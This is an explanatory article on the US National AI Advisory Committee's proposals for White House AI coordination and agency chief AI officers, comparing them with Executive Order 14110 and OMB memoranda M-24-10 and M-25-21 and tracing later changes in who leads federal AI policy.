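# The US National AI Advisory Committee's proposals for federal AI leadership and chief AI officers

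## The advisory committee and the leadership gaps it found

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the President on artificial intelligence. Its first report, in May 2023, dealt in part with who is in charge of AI inside the federal government. The committee asked President Biden to strengthen the small White House office that coordinates federal AI work, to create a single government-wide Chief Responsible AI Officer, and to give each agency a senior official, such as a chief AI officer, to lead its use of AI. Within a year, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 required agencies to name chief AI officers. Under President Trump, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 kept the post but changed its terms.

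*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) calls appointing such officials a "widely espoused, bipartisan recommendation", so NAIAC cannot take sole credit for the later orders.

The instruments discussed here differ in legal force. A statute is an act of Congress, and only Congress can amend it. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but a later President can revoke it. An OMB memorandum is an instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget that typically turns a statute or an order into specific duties with deadlines. The 24 CFO Act agencies, the large departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act, have the heaviest duties. The usual dividing line for seniority is the Senior Executive Service, the top rank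 of federal managers. It sits above GS-15, the highest grade of the General Schedule, the ordinary civil-service pay scale.

### A committee that can advise but not bind

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a National AI Initiative, covering federal AI research, training and coordination, and required the Secretary of Commerce to establish a committee to advise on it, which became NAIAC. The Act became law on January 1, 2021, according to *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, as part of that year's defense authorization law. It lists thirteen subjects for the committee to advise on. Most concern research, competitiveness, the workforce and the effects of AI on society, but one is "the management, coordination, and activities of the Initiative", and another is the use of the Initiative's resources to improve government operations. Those two are the committee's clearest basis for advising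 on who should run federal AI work.

The committee has no power over anyone who receives that advice. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) limits it to working "solely as an advisory body". (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that supports the committee.) The committee must report to the President and Congress at least once every three years through the Secretary of Commerce, who also appoints the members and can remove them. Nothing in the charter obliges the President or an agency to reply. The committee is also small, with 9 to 35 unpaid members, at least two meetings a year, operating costs of about $750,000 a year and the equivalent of two full-time staff.

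The Commerce Department initially appointed 27 experts, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The committee first met in May 2022, and its Year 1 report a year later listed 26 members (NAIAC, 2023). Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, was chair, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Other members came from universities, nonprofits, the AFL-CIO labor federation, and companies such as IBM and Workday.

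The report presents its 24 recommended actions as the consensus of the full committee. Four members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, added their own statement. They welcomed many of the recommendations but wanted the committee to build its work on a framework of civil and human rights. They also argued that agency action and executive orders would not be enough without legislation from Congress. They did not object to the proposed leadership posts.

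The committee's standing after the change of administration is less clear. On January 28, 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term, it voted for a draft report to the new administration with ten focus areas, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). A person familiar with the document told Nextgov/FCW that it would go first to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House. Matt Bracken of the news site FedScoop wrote at the time that it was not yet known how receptive Trump would be. In April 2025, a Federal Register notice (2025) included NAIAC among the committees for which NIST was seeking nominations.

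As of July 22, 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings. Nominations were still open, and a list of current members was available on request. The page also said that members may have to advise on topics in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The committee still exists in law, under a charter that runs to September 2028 unless it is ended or renewed sooner.

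### An office without a director

The same Act created the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set it up before the first Trump administration left office in January 2021. In its announcement, the White House called the office the "central hub" for federal coordination on AI research and policy.

The statutory duties are narrower than that phrase. The U.S. Code gives the office's director four:

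- to provide technical and administrative support to NAIAC and to an interagency committee on AI;
- to act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, industry, universities, state governments and others;
- to conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights organizations;
- to promote access across the government to the technologies, practices and expertise that come out of the Initiative.

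None of these duties gives NAIIO authority to direct an agency. The Act assigns the coordination of federal AI research and training programs to the interagency committee, which OSTP's director co-chairs and NAIIO supports. NAIAC's summary of the mandate goes further, describing NAIIO as overseeing interagency coordination. Filling NAIIO's vacancies would restore a working secretariat and a contact point, but the four duties alone would not let a new director force a department to comply.

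In 2023, NAIAC found that three full-time-equivalent detailees (employees on loan from other parts of government) had staffed the office for most of its existence. The report put the total number of advisors at nine. The Act expressly allows the use of detailees, but it also calls for "sufficient staff", and NAIAC judged that the office could not keep up its required output with so few. Detailees also normally return to their home agencies and take their accumulated knowledge with them. The office had been without a director since August 2022, nine months before the report came out. The post of US Chief Technology Officer, also in the White House, had been vacant for the whole of the Biden administration up to then.

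Part of the problem was that Congress never fully appropriated the money the Act authorized, which was more than $1 billion in fiscal year 2021 for AI work at NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. An authorization only permits spending. The agencies still delivered some large projects, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems, and 18 research institutes under the National Science Foundation.

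The committee also found "significant redundancy" among OSTP, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council, the Domestic Policy Council and several departments, which each set technology policy within their own domains. It therefore asked for a director and permanent staff at NAIIO, along with new coordinating posts above the agencies.

### No duty to name a senior official

As of May 2023, NAIAC wrote, no executive order or statute required an agency to designate a senior official to lead its AI efforts. The closest requirement was in Section 8(c) of Executive Order 13960, the December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, which told each agency to "specify the responsible official(s) at that agency who will coordinate implementation". Because the section set no minimum rank, an agency could comply by naming a junior employee, who the committee warned might lack the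 authority to make decisions.

The order's procedure shows why rank would matter. Each agency had to inventory its uses of AI and check them against the order's principles. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, it had to draw up plans to bring any system that fell short into line or retire it. The "responsible official(s)" had to approve those plans, and the agency was to try to carry them out within another 180 days. Retiring a system can mean overruling the manager whose program depends on it, which a mid-level analyst is badly placed to do, even with the right title.

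NAIAC contrasted this with the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which aimed to make agencies use data and evaluation in their decisions. It required every agency to name a chief data officer, an evaluation officer and a statistical official. OMB then issued memorandum M-19-23, which gave agencies guidance on designating these officials and on what their roles should involve. So by 2023 agencies had an officer for their data but no equivalent for the AI systems that run on the same data.

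The committee proposed to follow the precedent of chief data officers, with an executive order to create the post and an OMB memorandum to define it. The precedent is weaker as evidence that this approach works, because NAIAC compared how the law defined the two kinds of official but offered no figures on whether agencies handled data better once they had chief data officers. Congress also wrote the data posts into statute, whereas the committee suggested that the President create the AI posts by executive order, which a successor could undo.

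### The study behind the diagnosis

The committee's evidence that weak leadership had consequences came from Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022), a Stanford white paper titled *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. The researchers checked whether the government had met the requirements of Executive Order 13859 of 2019 on American leadership in AI, Executive Order 13960, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They looked for public proof that the responsible body had met each requirement, and searched more than 200 agencies for the documents that the two orders required agencies to publish. They could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements.

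Two documents mattered most. Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish an AI plan, setting out how they would follow OMB's guidance on regulating AI applications. Executive Order 13960 required the inventories of agencies' own AI uses. NAIAC reprinted the counts in an appendix:

| Required document | Agencies counted | Agencies that had not published it |
| --- | --- | --- |
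| AI plan | 40 cabinet-level departments and independent regulators | 36 (90%) |
| AI plan | the same 40, plus the US Agency for International Development | 36 (87.8%) |
| AI use inventory | 220, the widest possible count | about 80% |
| AI use inventory | 23 large agencies known to have a significant AI use in 2020 | 13 (56.5%) |

Five of 41 agencies had published AI plans: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Agency for International Development. Wang and colleagues' follow-up two years later gives 5 of 40, probably because of a mistake over whether to count the development agency. Both figures are about 12 percent.

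Lawrence, Cui and Ho concluded that so much non-compliance "suggests a leadership vacuum and capacity gap" in the agencies and nationally. "Suggests" is suitably cautious, because the counts measure only publication and the cause has to be inferred. Some agencies may have done the work without posting it. For the inventories, the order also did not make clear whether an agency with no AI uses, or with good reason to keep them private, had to publish a notice to that effect. The figure for the 23 large agencies is the most telling in the table because all of them were known to use AI, which largely removes the uncertainty about agencies with no uses to report. The AI plans are less direct evidence for a chief AI officer than they appear, because they concerned how agencies regulate other people's AI, whereas the proposed official would mainly oversee the agency's own.

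Some of the failures were in the central offices that set policy for all agencies. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, with a draft due in July 2021 and a final version in March 2022. It also required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to establish a job category for AI work by July 2022. Neither had appeared when NAIAC reported in May 2023. Having a senior AI official in every department would not have produced either one, which supports the committee's decision to ask for central leadership as well.

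The study was not independent of the committee. Daniel Ho, one of the study's three authors, was a member of NAIAC, and the Year 1 report thanks the other two, Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui, for supporting the committee's work. The committee's agreement with the "leadership vacuum" reading therefore adds little evidence for it, though the overlap is no reason to doubt the study's counts, which rest on whether agencies had posted documents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided better corroboration in 2023. Wang and colleagues recount that it also found key requirements unmet, including the overdue OMB guidance and the missing job category.

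## Staffing and coordinating AI policy from the White House

NAIAC requested more money for NIST and four changes at the White House. To repair the existing structure, it wanted immediate appointments to two vacant posts and a permanent staff for NAIIO. It also wanted to add a government-wide Chief Responsible AI Officer (CRAIO) and a cabinet-level Emerging Technology Council.

NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) presents these as alternative ways to organize AI leadership, each of which could be sufficient. The committee said the choice of a lead office had to take account of "the internal workings, relationships, and dynamics within the White House". That is a reasonable position for outside advisers, since a post's influence depends heavily on who has the President's confidence. But it also meant that a President could adopt the easiest item and fairly claim to have followed the advice. The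 committee only hinted at its priorities. It wanted the appointments made at once, and it thought the council could fill in until OSTP and NAIIO were stronger.

### A director and six permanent staff

The request for a NAIIO director was the easiest to justify, because Title 15, §9412 of the U.S. Code already required the head of OSTP to appoint one. NAIAC also asked for a US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), and argued that both roles were critical to consistent AI policy across the executive branch.

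The committee asked for at least six full-time employees, twice the number then on loan to the office. It wanted permanent staff who knew both trustworthy AI governance and how the executive branch coordinates its work. It gave no workload estimate to support that number.

The office did get a director. In 2023 the Biden administration made Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley law professor, deputy CTO for policy and a principal adviser to NAIIO, according to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*. She succeeded Lynne Parker, who had left the year before. An archived White House page from the Biden years lists Mulligan in two demanding jobs, NAIIO Director and Principal Deputy CTO. The page names no CTO above her, so the request for a CTO appears to have gone unmet under Biden.

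No public evidence shows that NAIIO ever reached six permanent employees. *Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the office as having a director and staff on detail from other agencies, the arrangement NAIAC wanted to end. GAO named no director, and its description closely follows the wording of the statute, so it is better evidence of how the office is supposed to work than of who was working there. OSTP officials declined to meet GAO's auditors for the review but sent written comments.

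The office's legal basis is also temporary. GAO notes that the President's duty to carry out the National AI Initiative, partly through NAIIO, expires in January 2031. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) was considering reauthorizing the underlying Act when it called OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, to a hearing in January 2026. Reauthorization would let Congress write a staffing minimum into law.

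### A Chief Responsible AI Officer

NAIAC proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer so that one official would be answerable for carrying out AI policy across the government. The President would create the post by executive order and define its authority to coordinate with agencies. The officer would put trustworthy AI principles into practice across agencies, lead a common strategy, and manage the response to executive orders on AI. The officer would also decide whether agencies without a chief AI officer needed one, and set up a way of working with counterparts in every agency that uses AI. NAIAC also wanted the officer to consult the public, particularly communities affected by AI systems.

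The committee suggested placing the officer in either OMB or NAIIO, reporting to that office's director. Its wording was neutral, but the choice matters because OMB can bind agencies and reviews their budgets, while NAIIO can do neither. In May 2023, a CRAIO at NAIIO would also have had no director to report to. NAIIO's advantage is that it works only on AI, whereas at OMB, AI competes for attention with everything else the government does. Because the post's main purpose was to get agencies to comply, OMB was the better choice.

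Neither Biden nor Trump created the post as NAIAC described it. The closest match is the Federal Chief Information Officer (CIO), the OMB official in charge of government-wide information technology, who chairs the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) Council. NAIAC also wanted the CRAIO to build a structure for working with agency counterparts, and the council is the closest match to that.

MeriTalk reported in 2024 that OMB and OSTP had been convening agencies' chief AI officers since December 2023. Clare Martorana, then Federal CIO, chaired the officers' council, and Austin Bonner, a deputy CTO at OSTP, was vice chair. The early meetings helped agencies prepare for M-24-10.

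In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the council, but his administration then created its own version. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which is OMB's M-25-21, required OMB's director, or a senior OMB official chosen by the director, to convene the council within 90 days. The members are the chief AI officers of the CFO Act agencies, with representatives of OSTP, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and any other agencies the chair picks. They coordinate AI use outside national security systems and share templates, technical resources and good examples. The council expires after five years, in April 2030, unless OMB's director extends it.

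The restart was slow, at least in public. The 90 days ended at the start of July 2025. On July 23 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for making the council "the primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption", according to MeriTalk. Under the plan, the council would also work with six existing councils, including those for chief data officers, chief information officers and privacy. MeriTalk searched for the council's status, functions and membership at the time but found nothing.

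The council's public website is inconsistent about who chairs it. The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page gives the chair the title "Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer", which sounds much like a CRAIO. But the only leader listed there is Gregory Barbaccia, as Federal CIO, and the *About CAIOC* page names the Federal CIO as chair. M-25-21 creates no separate federal chief AI officer, so the title looks like a second name for an existing job.

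The membership page also lists only 21 agencies. It omits three of the 24 CFO Act agencies on OMB's 2024 roster of chief AI officers: the Small Business Administration, the Social Security Administration and the Agency for International Development. The Trump administration has dismantled the last of these, but the other two still run large public programs. M-25-21 gives their chief AI officers seats on the council, so either the list is incomplete or the council is missing two members it should have.

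How much the council's character has changed is disputable. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, argue that its form survived the change of administration while its purpose moved from managing risk to speeding up adoption. The two administrations' memoranda and orders support that reading, but the paper's personnel figures add little support. Denford, Dawson and Desouza report that 89 percent of Trump-era members came from a previous job in government, against 19 percent of Biden-era members. However, they coded Biden-era members by their last role before joining and Trump-era members by their current role, which for a sitting official is nearly always in government. Six of their nine "Trump-era" members were also on OMB's 2024 list of chief AI officers, under Biden. Both of their member lists also include the Secretary of State, who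 was not the State Department's chief AI officer on OMB's 2024 list.

The Federal CIO sits in OMB, as NAIAC recommended for the Chief Responsible AI Officer (CRAIO), and already works with the agencies. But the office has no dedicated mandate from the President and no duty to consult affected communities, and AI is only part of its work. The government therefore has no CRAIO, although the Federal CIO is responsible for much of the coordinating work.

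### An Emerging Technology Council

The council was the most ambitious of the proposals. It would have covered emerging technologies, including AI, and given equal weight to three "pillars": civil rights and equity, the economy, and national security. NAIAC suggested the Vice President as chair and listed 18 other possible members: the White House chief of staff, the national security advisor, the directors of OSTP, OMB and national intelligence, the heads of the economic and domestic policy councils, the US Trade Representative and ten department heads.

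The appeal of coordinating AI policy from the White House is that someone senior could settle disputes that agency staff can't, such as one between the Commerce Department's interest in exports and the Pentagon's interest in secrecy. NAIAC cited earlier recommendations for a White House coordinating body from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, and from a later think-tank panel. Senators Michael Bennet and Ben Sasse proposed a version in 2021, and four House members proposed one in 2022, but Congress adopted neither.

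The new office NAIAC proposed could overlap with existing ones, and NAIAC itself had complained of redundancy among White House offices. By September 2025, GAO had identified ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work, six of which had some coordinating duties. One of them, the National Science and Technology Council, already includes the President and cabinet secretaries.

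NAIAC replied that its council would not replace the National Security Council, the National Economic Council or the science and technology council, and would not take over the independent work of departments. It would link these bodies and take up issues that fall between them. This reply addresses the worry about displacement better than the one about overlap. Adding a council without removing any necessarily means more meetings, which are justified only if the new council can decide things the others cannot. The committee did not say what its council could decide, who would staff it, or when an issue would go there instead of to the National Security Council. However, the coordinating groups on GAO's list deal mainly with research and science policy, so a forum that considered trade, labor, civil rights and security together would have filled a gap.

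Five months later, Executive Order 14110 created something close to it, the White House AI Council. The President's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council, which included cabinet secretaries and the heads of White House offices. Its job was to coordinate agencies so that they developed and carried out AI policy on time, including the more than 100 requirements that GAO counted in the order itself. The council was narrower than NAIAC's design because it dealt only with AI, and the Vice President did not chair it. The order also did not adopt the three equal pillars.

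This proposal got the fullest response of all the White House proposals, but the response was short-lived. The council's only legal basis was the order that created it, which Trump revoked about fifteen months later. The council is not among GAO's ten groups, but NAIIO is, despite its weak powers and uncertain staffing, because Congress created it.

### The advice to the second Trump administration

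In its draft report of January 2025, NAIAC again asked for a fully staffed NAIIO. It was more specific this time about the chain of command, recommending that the President consider putting a senior leader in the Executive Office, such as a CTO, in charge of AI, and that NAIIO's director report to that person. The committee's model was Kratsios, who had been CTO in Trump's first term. The CTO would work with the Federal CIO on agencies' adoption of AI, with OSTP's director on research spending, and with OMB's regulatory office on major rules.

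The draft's proposals on AI in government replace the CRAIO and the Emerging Technology Council with one accountable senior official. This design is simpler and probably better, since it avoids the overlap problem and the question of whether a CRAIO inside NAIIO would have any influence. But the committee asked for NAIIO staff again, 20 months after its first request, which suggests it did not think that request had succeeded.

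The public copy of the report is still labeled "draft" and "pre-decisional", and it is unclear whether a final version followed. The report also incorrectly states that Trump signed the National AI Initiative Act in 2019. The Act became law in January 2021, over his veto.

### Who leads AI policy now

In December 2024, Trump had already named David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, as his "AI and crypto czar", a senior role advising on policy. Kratsios returned as director of OSTP, a more senior post than the one NAIAC had suggested for him, and he still held it in October 2026, according to the White House. For a while, the administration had prominent people in charge of AI policy, though not in the structure NAIAC had proposed.

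That arrangement broke down in 2026. Sacks stepped down early in the year and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory panel. By June, another White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on their work, including the push to override state AI laws. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had become involved after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about the effect of Anthropic's Mythos model on the financial sector. Bessent had also clashed with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. NAIAC had described a similar situation three years earlier, in which each office worked on AI from within its own domain.

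On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes him as Sacks's successor as czar. Clayton had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a US attorney. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), so its report is due in early 2027.

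The Force is the third design for a senior White House body on AI since 2023:

| | Emerging Technology Council | White House AI Council | Super Intelligence Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Proposed May 2023, never created | October 2023 to January 2025 | Announced October 2026 |
| Chair | The Vice President, as one option | Deputy chief of staff for policy | Director of national intelligence |
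| Other members | 18 senior White House officials and department heads | Cabinet secretaries and heads of White House offices | Named at launch: the Federal Trade Commission chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the personnel director |
| Main task | Link technology policy across rights, the economy and security | Coordinate agencies' AI policies | Coordinate federal dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, and public interest and religious groups |

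Clayton has the direct access to the President that NAIAC wanted for its council, and the Force, which is much smaller than that council, may reach agreement more easily. But he leads the Force while also running the intelligence community, and Trump named no members from OMB or OSTP. GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists him as the White House's AI lead, which is accurate for policy toward the industry and the public. For agencies' own use of AI, OMB still issues the binding instructions, and the chief AI officers still meet under its Federal CIO.

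## Defining the chief AI officer's job in each agency

Agencies choose and run most of the AI systems that the federal government uses, so White House coordination can have only a limited effect. NAIAC wanted each agency to have a senior official who could decide whether the agency should use an AI tool at all. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the two OMB memoranda gave the chief AI officer (CAIO) as much power over individual systems.

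### Five steps for each agency

NAIAC recommended five steps:

1. Map who leads. Agencies and the White House would chart who has primary authority over AI in each agency, who is on the leadership team, and whom to contact about AI development and policy.
2. Appoint a senior official to lead the agency's AI work, with the authority and resources to do it.
3. Bring the deputy secretaries together. OMB would revive its meetings of departments' second-in-command officials through the President's Management Council, if these had lapsed, and add AI to the agenda.
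4. Write an agency AI strategy. It would cover pilot projects, unnecessary barriers, testing, protection against discrimination, and proof of vendors' claims.
5. Buy and build AI responsibly. Staff would start each project by asking whether AI is the best solution. They would then test the system against the way the agency already does the job, and give people a way to report harm and seek redress.

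The senior official's duties would include speaking for the agency on AI, finding and overseeing pilots, removing internal obstacles, overseeing compliance with the law, checking that purchases fit the agency's principles for trustworthy AI, and setting up the agency's internal governance bodies. Before any of that, the official would determine "whether an AI tool is appropriate to adopt in the first place".

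That last power makes the job more than a compliance post. A compliance officer checks whether a program office has done the required tests on the tool it wants, while NAIAC's official could stop the project after concluding that a simpler method would work better. But the committee gave the same person a "dual obligation" to promote AI and to keep it trustworthy, and did not explain what should happen when the two conflict. One argument for combining these duties is that program offices would probably try to avoid an official who could only block projects. The danger is that an official judged by how much AI the agency adopts has a reason to approve weak projects.

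The committee offered three ways to fill the post. An existing chief technology officer or chief information officer (CIO) could take on the duties, provided the agency expanded that person's authority and resources. The administration could appoint a separate chief AI officer, who would work with the CIO and the chief data officer. An agency that already had a responsible AI officer could give the post to that person or their superior.

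### From advice to requirement

As NAIAC had suggested, the Biden administration issued an executive order and then an OMB memorandum. Section 10.1(b) of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance and agencies another 60 days to name their CAIOs. It gave CAIOs "primary responsibility" for coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risks, and left OMB to decide their rank and reporting lines. It also called for the 24 CFO Act agencies to develop AI strategies and set up AI Governance Boards or similar arrangements to bring senior leaders together.

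OMB released a draft two days after President Biden signed the order. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), came out on March 28, 2024, the order's deadline.

M-24-10 covered far more agencies than NAIAC's minimum of the cabinet-level and CFO Act agencies. The committee had noted that the government has hundreds of agencies and sub-agencies, some with little AI or few staff. OMB required nearly all executive agencies to name a CAIO, with a few exceptions such as the Federal Election Commission. It included independent regulators, which the executive order had left out, because the memorandum was also based on two statutes that define "agency" more broadly. An agency with no AI could post a statement saying so instead of a compliance plan, but it still needed a CAIO.

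President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not cancel M-24-10. Executive Order 14179, which replaced the revoked order, required officials to review the actions agencies had taken under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). M-24-10 remained in effect until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). M-25-21 cites statutes as the basis for the guidance as a whole and for agencies' AI inventories, but none that creates the CAIO post. A later administration could therefore abolish the post with another memorandum. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill of July 2023, would have written the post into statute, and Representatives Gerry Connolly and Andrew Garbarino announced a House version in June 2024, as FedScoop (2024) reported.

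### Three versions of the job

The table compares NAIAC's proposals with OMB's requirements under each President. "Exempting" a use means deciding that OMB's safeguards for riskier AI do not apply to it, while "waiving" a safeguard means excusing a system from a safeguard that does apply.

| | NAIAC, May 2023 | OMB's M-24-10, March 2024 | OMB's M-25-21, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies covered | At least cabinet-level and CFO Act agencies | Nearly all executive agencies | Nearly all executive agencies |
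| Rank | Senior Executive Service, Senior Level or political appointee | Senior Executive Service or equivalent at CFO Act agencies; at least GS-15 elsewhere | Senior Executive Service or equivalent at CFO Act agencies; at least GS-14 elsewhere |
| May an existing official hold the post? | Yes, with enough added resources and authority | Yes, with significant AI expertise; at CFO Act agencies, AI must be a primary role | Yes, with significant AI expertise |
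| Authority and access to the deputy head | Authority to decide on adoption; no stated access to the deputy | Primary responsibility for carrying out the memorandum; regular contact with the deputy | Authority to perform the listed duties; regular contact with the deputy |
| Power over individual AI uses | Decides whether a tool is appropriate | Only the officer may exempt a use or waive a safeguard, under set conditions | Only the officer may waive a safeguard or certify a pilot; other officials may exempt a use |
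| Money and staff | "Sufficient" resources, including staff; no amounts | Agency head must consider needs and seek funds if necessary; no minimum | "Appropriate" resources; no minimum |
| Governance board | Official sets up internal governance bodies | CFO Act agencies; deputy chairs, officer is vice chair; meets at least twice a year | CFO Act agencies; deputy-level chair, officer is vice chair; no minimum number of meetings |
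| Strategy | Every agency | CFO Act agencies, within 365 days | CFO Act agencies, within 180 days |
| Public disclosure | Agencies publicize their actions "where appropriate" | Strategy, compliance plan, AI inventory, summaries of exemptions and waivers; notice to people whom the AI is likely to affect | The same documents; no general duty to notify people |

The drop from GS-15 to GS-14 may matter little at an agency of 50 people, where a GS-14 may work down the hall from the head. But it also applies at some large regulators that are not CFO Act agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, where a mid-level manager would find it much harder to overrule a division director. The requirement for regular contact with the deputy head is the better protection, and M-25-21 kept it.

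All three texts are vague about money, although an earlier proposal had been specific. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had asked for responsible AI leads at seven national security agencies, including the Defense Department and the FBI. Its *Funding Recommendation Table* allotted $21.5 million for one lead and two supporting staff at each, plus leads for the armed services. An auditor could quickly check an agency against a standard like that, whereas almost any agency can claim that its resources are "appropriate".

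### Who decides about a particular system

M-24-10 set minimum safeguards for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards included real-world testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. OMB also listed uses of AI that agencies had to presume met this definition.

The CAIO could exempt a listed use by determining that it did not meet the definition. The CAIO could also waive a safeguard, but only if following it would increase risks to rights or safety overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Both decisions required a written risk assessment of the specific system, or of a group of nearly identical ones. The CAIO could not delegate these decisions and had to report each one to OMB within 30 days. The agency had to recertify them every year and publish a summary of each.

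M-25-21 calls the riskier group "high-impact AI" and keeps the waiver rules almost word for word. (Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) describes public disclosure of waivers as new, but M-24-10 had already required it.) The exemption rules changed much more. Now "an appropriate agency official" can decide that a listed use is not high-impact and need only notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can reverse the decision at any time and must give OMB a record of it on request. The CAIO therefore reviews exemptions instead of making them, and the memorandum does not guarantee the time and staff needed for that review.

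This could matter in hiring. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as presumptively high-impact, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A personnel manager can now cite that advice in a notice to the CAIO, whereas under M-24-10 the manager would have had to persuade the CAIO to assess the specific tool.

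M-25-21 also tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use, and encourages them to pick whoever is accountable for the program's results. This helps because one officer cannot know hundreds of systems well, and program managers will have to deal with the consequences if a system fails. But program managers also tend to want the tool most. As a partial check, someone in the agency who did not help develop a high-impact system must review its impact assessment, and the official accepting the risk must receive any comments, though M-25-21 does not give the reviewer a veto.

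The CAIO did gain one power in 2025. A pilot of limited scale and duration can skip the minimum safeguards if the CAIO certifies it. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people who interact with the AI opt in or out. M-24-10 had excluded only the evaluation of products before purchase and the testing needed to comply with the memorandum.

NAIAC had proposed giving the CAIO a general power to turn down a tool, but neither memorandum did so. Under either one, the CAIO could not forbid an office to buy a low-risk chatbot just because it was useless. M-24-10 came closest to granting the power. It made the CAIO responsible, with colleagues, for controls to keep noncompliant AI out of use, and it barred riskier systems whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh their risks. M-25-21 omits both provisions, though it still requires agencies to stop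 using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards.

### The governance board and the duties that M-25-21 dropped

NAIAC suggested that deputy secretaries from different agencies exchange information on AI policy in meetings run by OMB. OMB instead had each CFO Act agency's deputy chair an AI Governance Board inside the agency, with the CAIO as vice chair. This is probably more useful to a CAIO in a dispute, because the agency's own deputy can settle it.

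M-24-10, the 2024 rule, required the full board, including the deputy, to meet at least twice a year and stated that agencies should not assign the chair or vice chair's role to anyone else. M-25-21, the current rule, dropped both provisions. It also shortened the list of required members. Officials responsible for equity are no longer on the list, and those responsible for procurement, personnel and program evaluation need to take part only "when relevant". Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties officials are still on it.

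OMB cut the CAIO's list of duties from 21 items to 10, partly by merging some of them. It dropped others, including conducting risk assessments, promoting equity and inclusion in AI governance, and working with civil rights officials to identify AI that affects people's rights. The CAIO is no longer explicitly responsible for writing the agency's strategy and compliance plan, although the agency must still produce both. OMB also gave the CAIO a new duty to help track AI spending.

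Brookings found the continuity between the two administrations' memoranda more striking than the change, while the Federation of American Scientists called M-25-21 a "more flexible, agency-driven model". Both descriptions are fair, because the posts, boards and public documents largely remained, but many decisions about individual systems moved from the CAIO to program officials.

### A chief information officer with a second title

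Suppose a large department gives the chief AI officer title to its chief information officer, a career member of the Senior Executive Service. She knows AI well and meets the deputy secretary every month, but she spends nearly all her time on networks, cybersecurity and software contracts. The department gives her no extra staff or money.

The appointment falls short of NAIAC's standard. Her rank is high enough, but the committee accepted CIOs only if the agency gave them sufficient resources and authority for the added work. The appointment probably fails under M-24-10 too, because a primary role of the CAIO at a CFO Act agency had to be AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general". This is uncertain because OMB never stated how much of the job AI had to take up. The appointment passes under M-25-21, which dropped that condition, since her expertise, rank and access are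 all adequate. If she knew little about AI, she would fail under both memoranda on paper, but OMB set no test of "significant expertise".

A GS-14 CIO at a small agency would be ineligible to serve as chief AI officer under M-24-10 but not under M-25-21. NAIAC's minimum would not have covered the agency.

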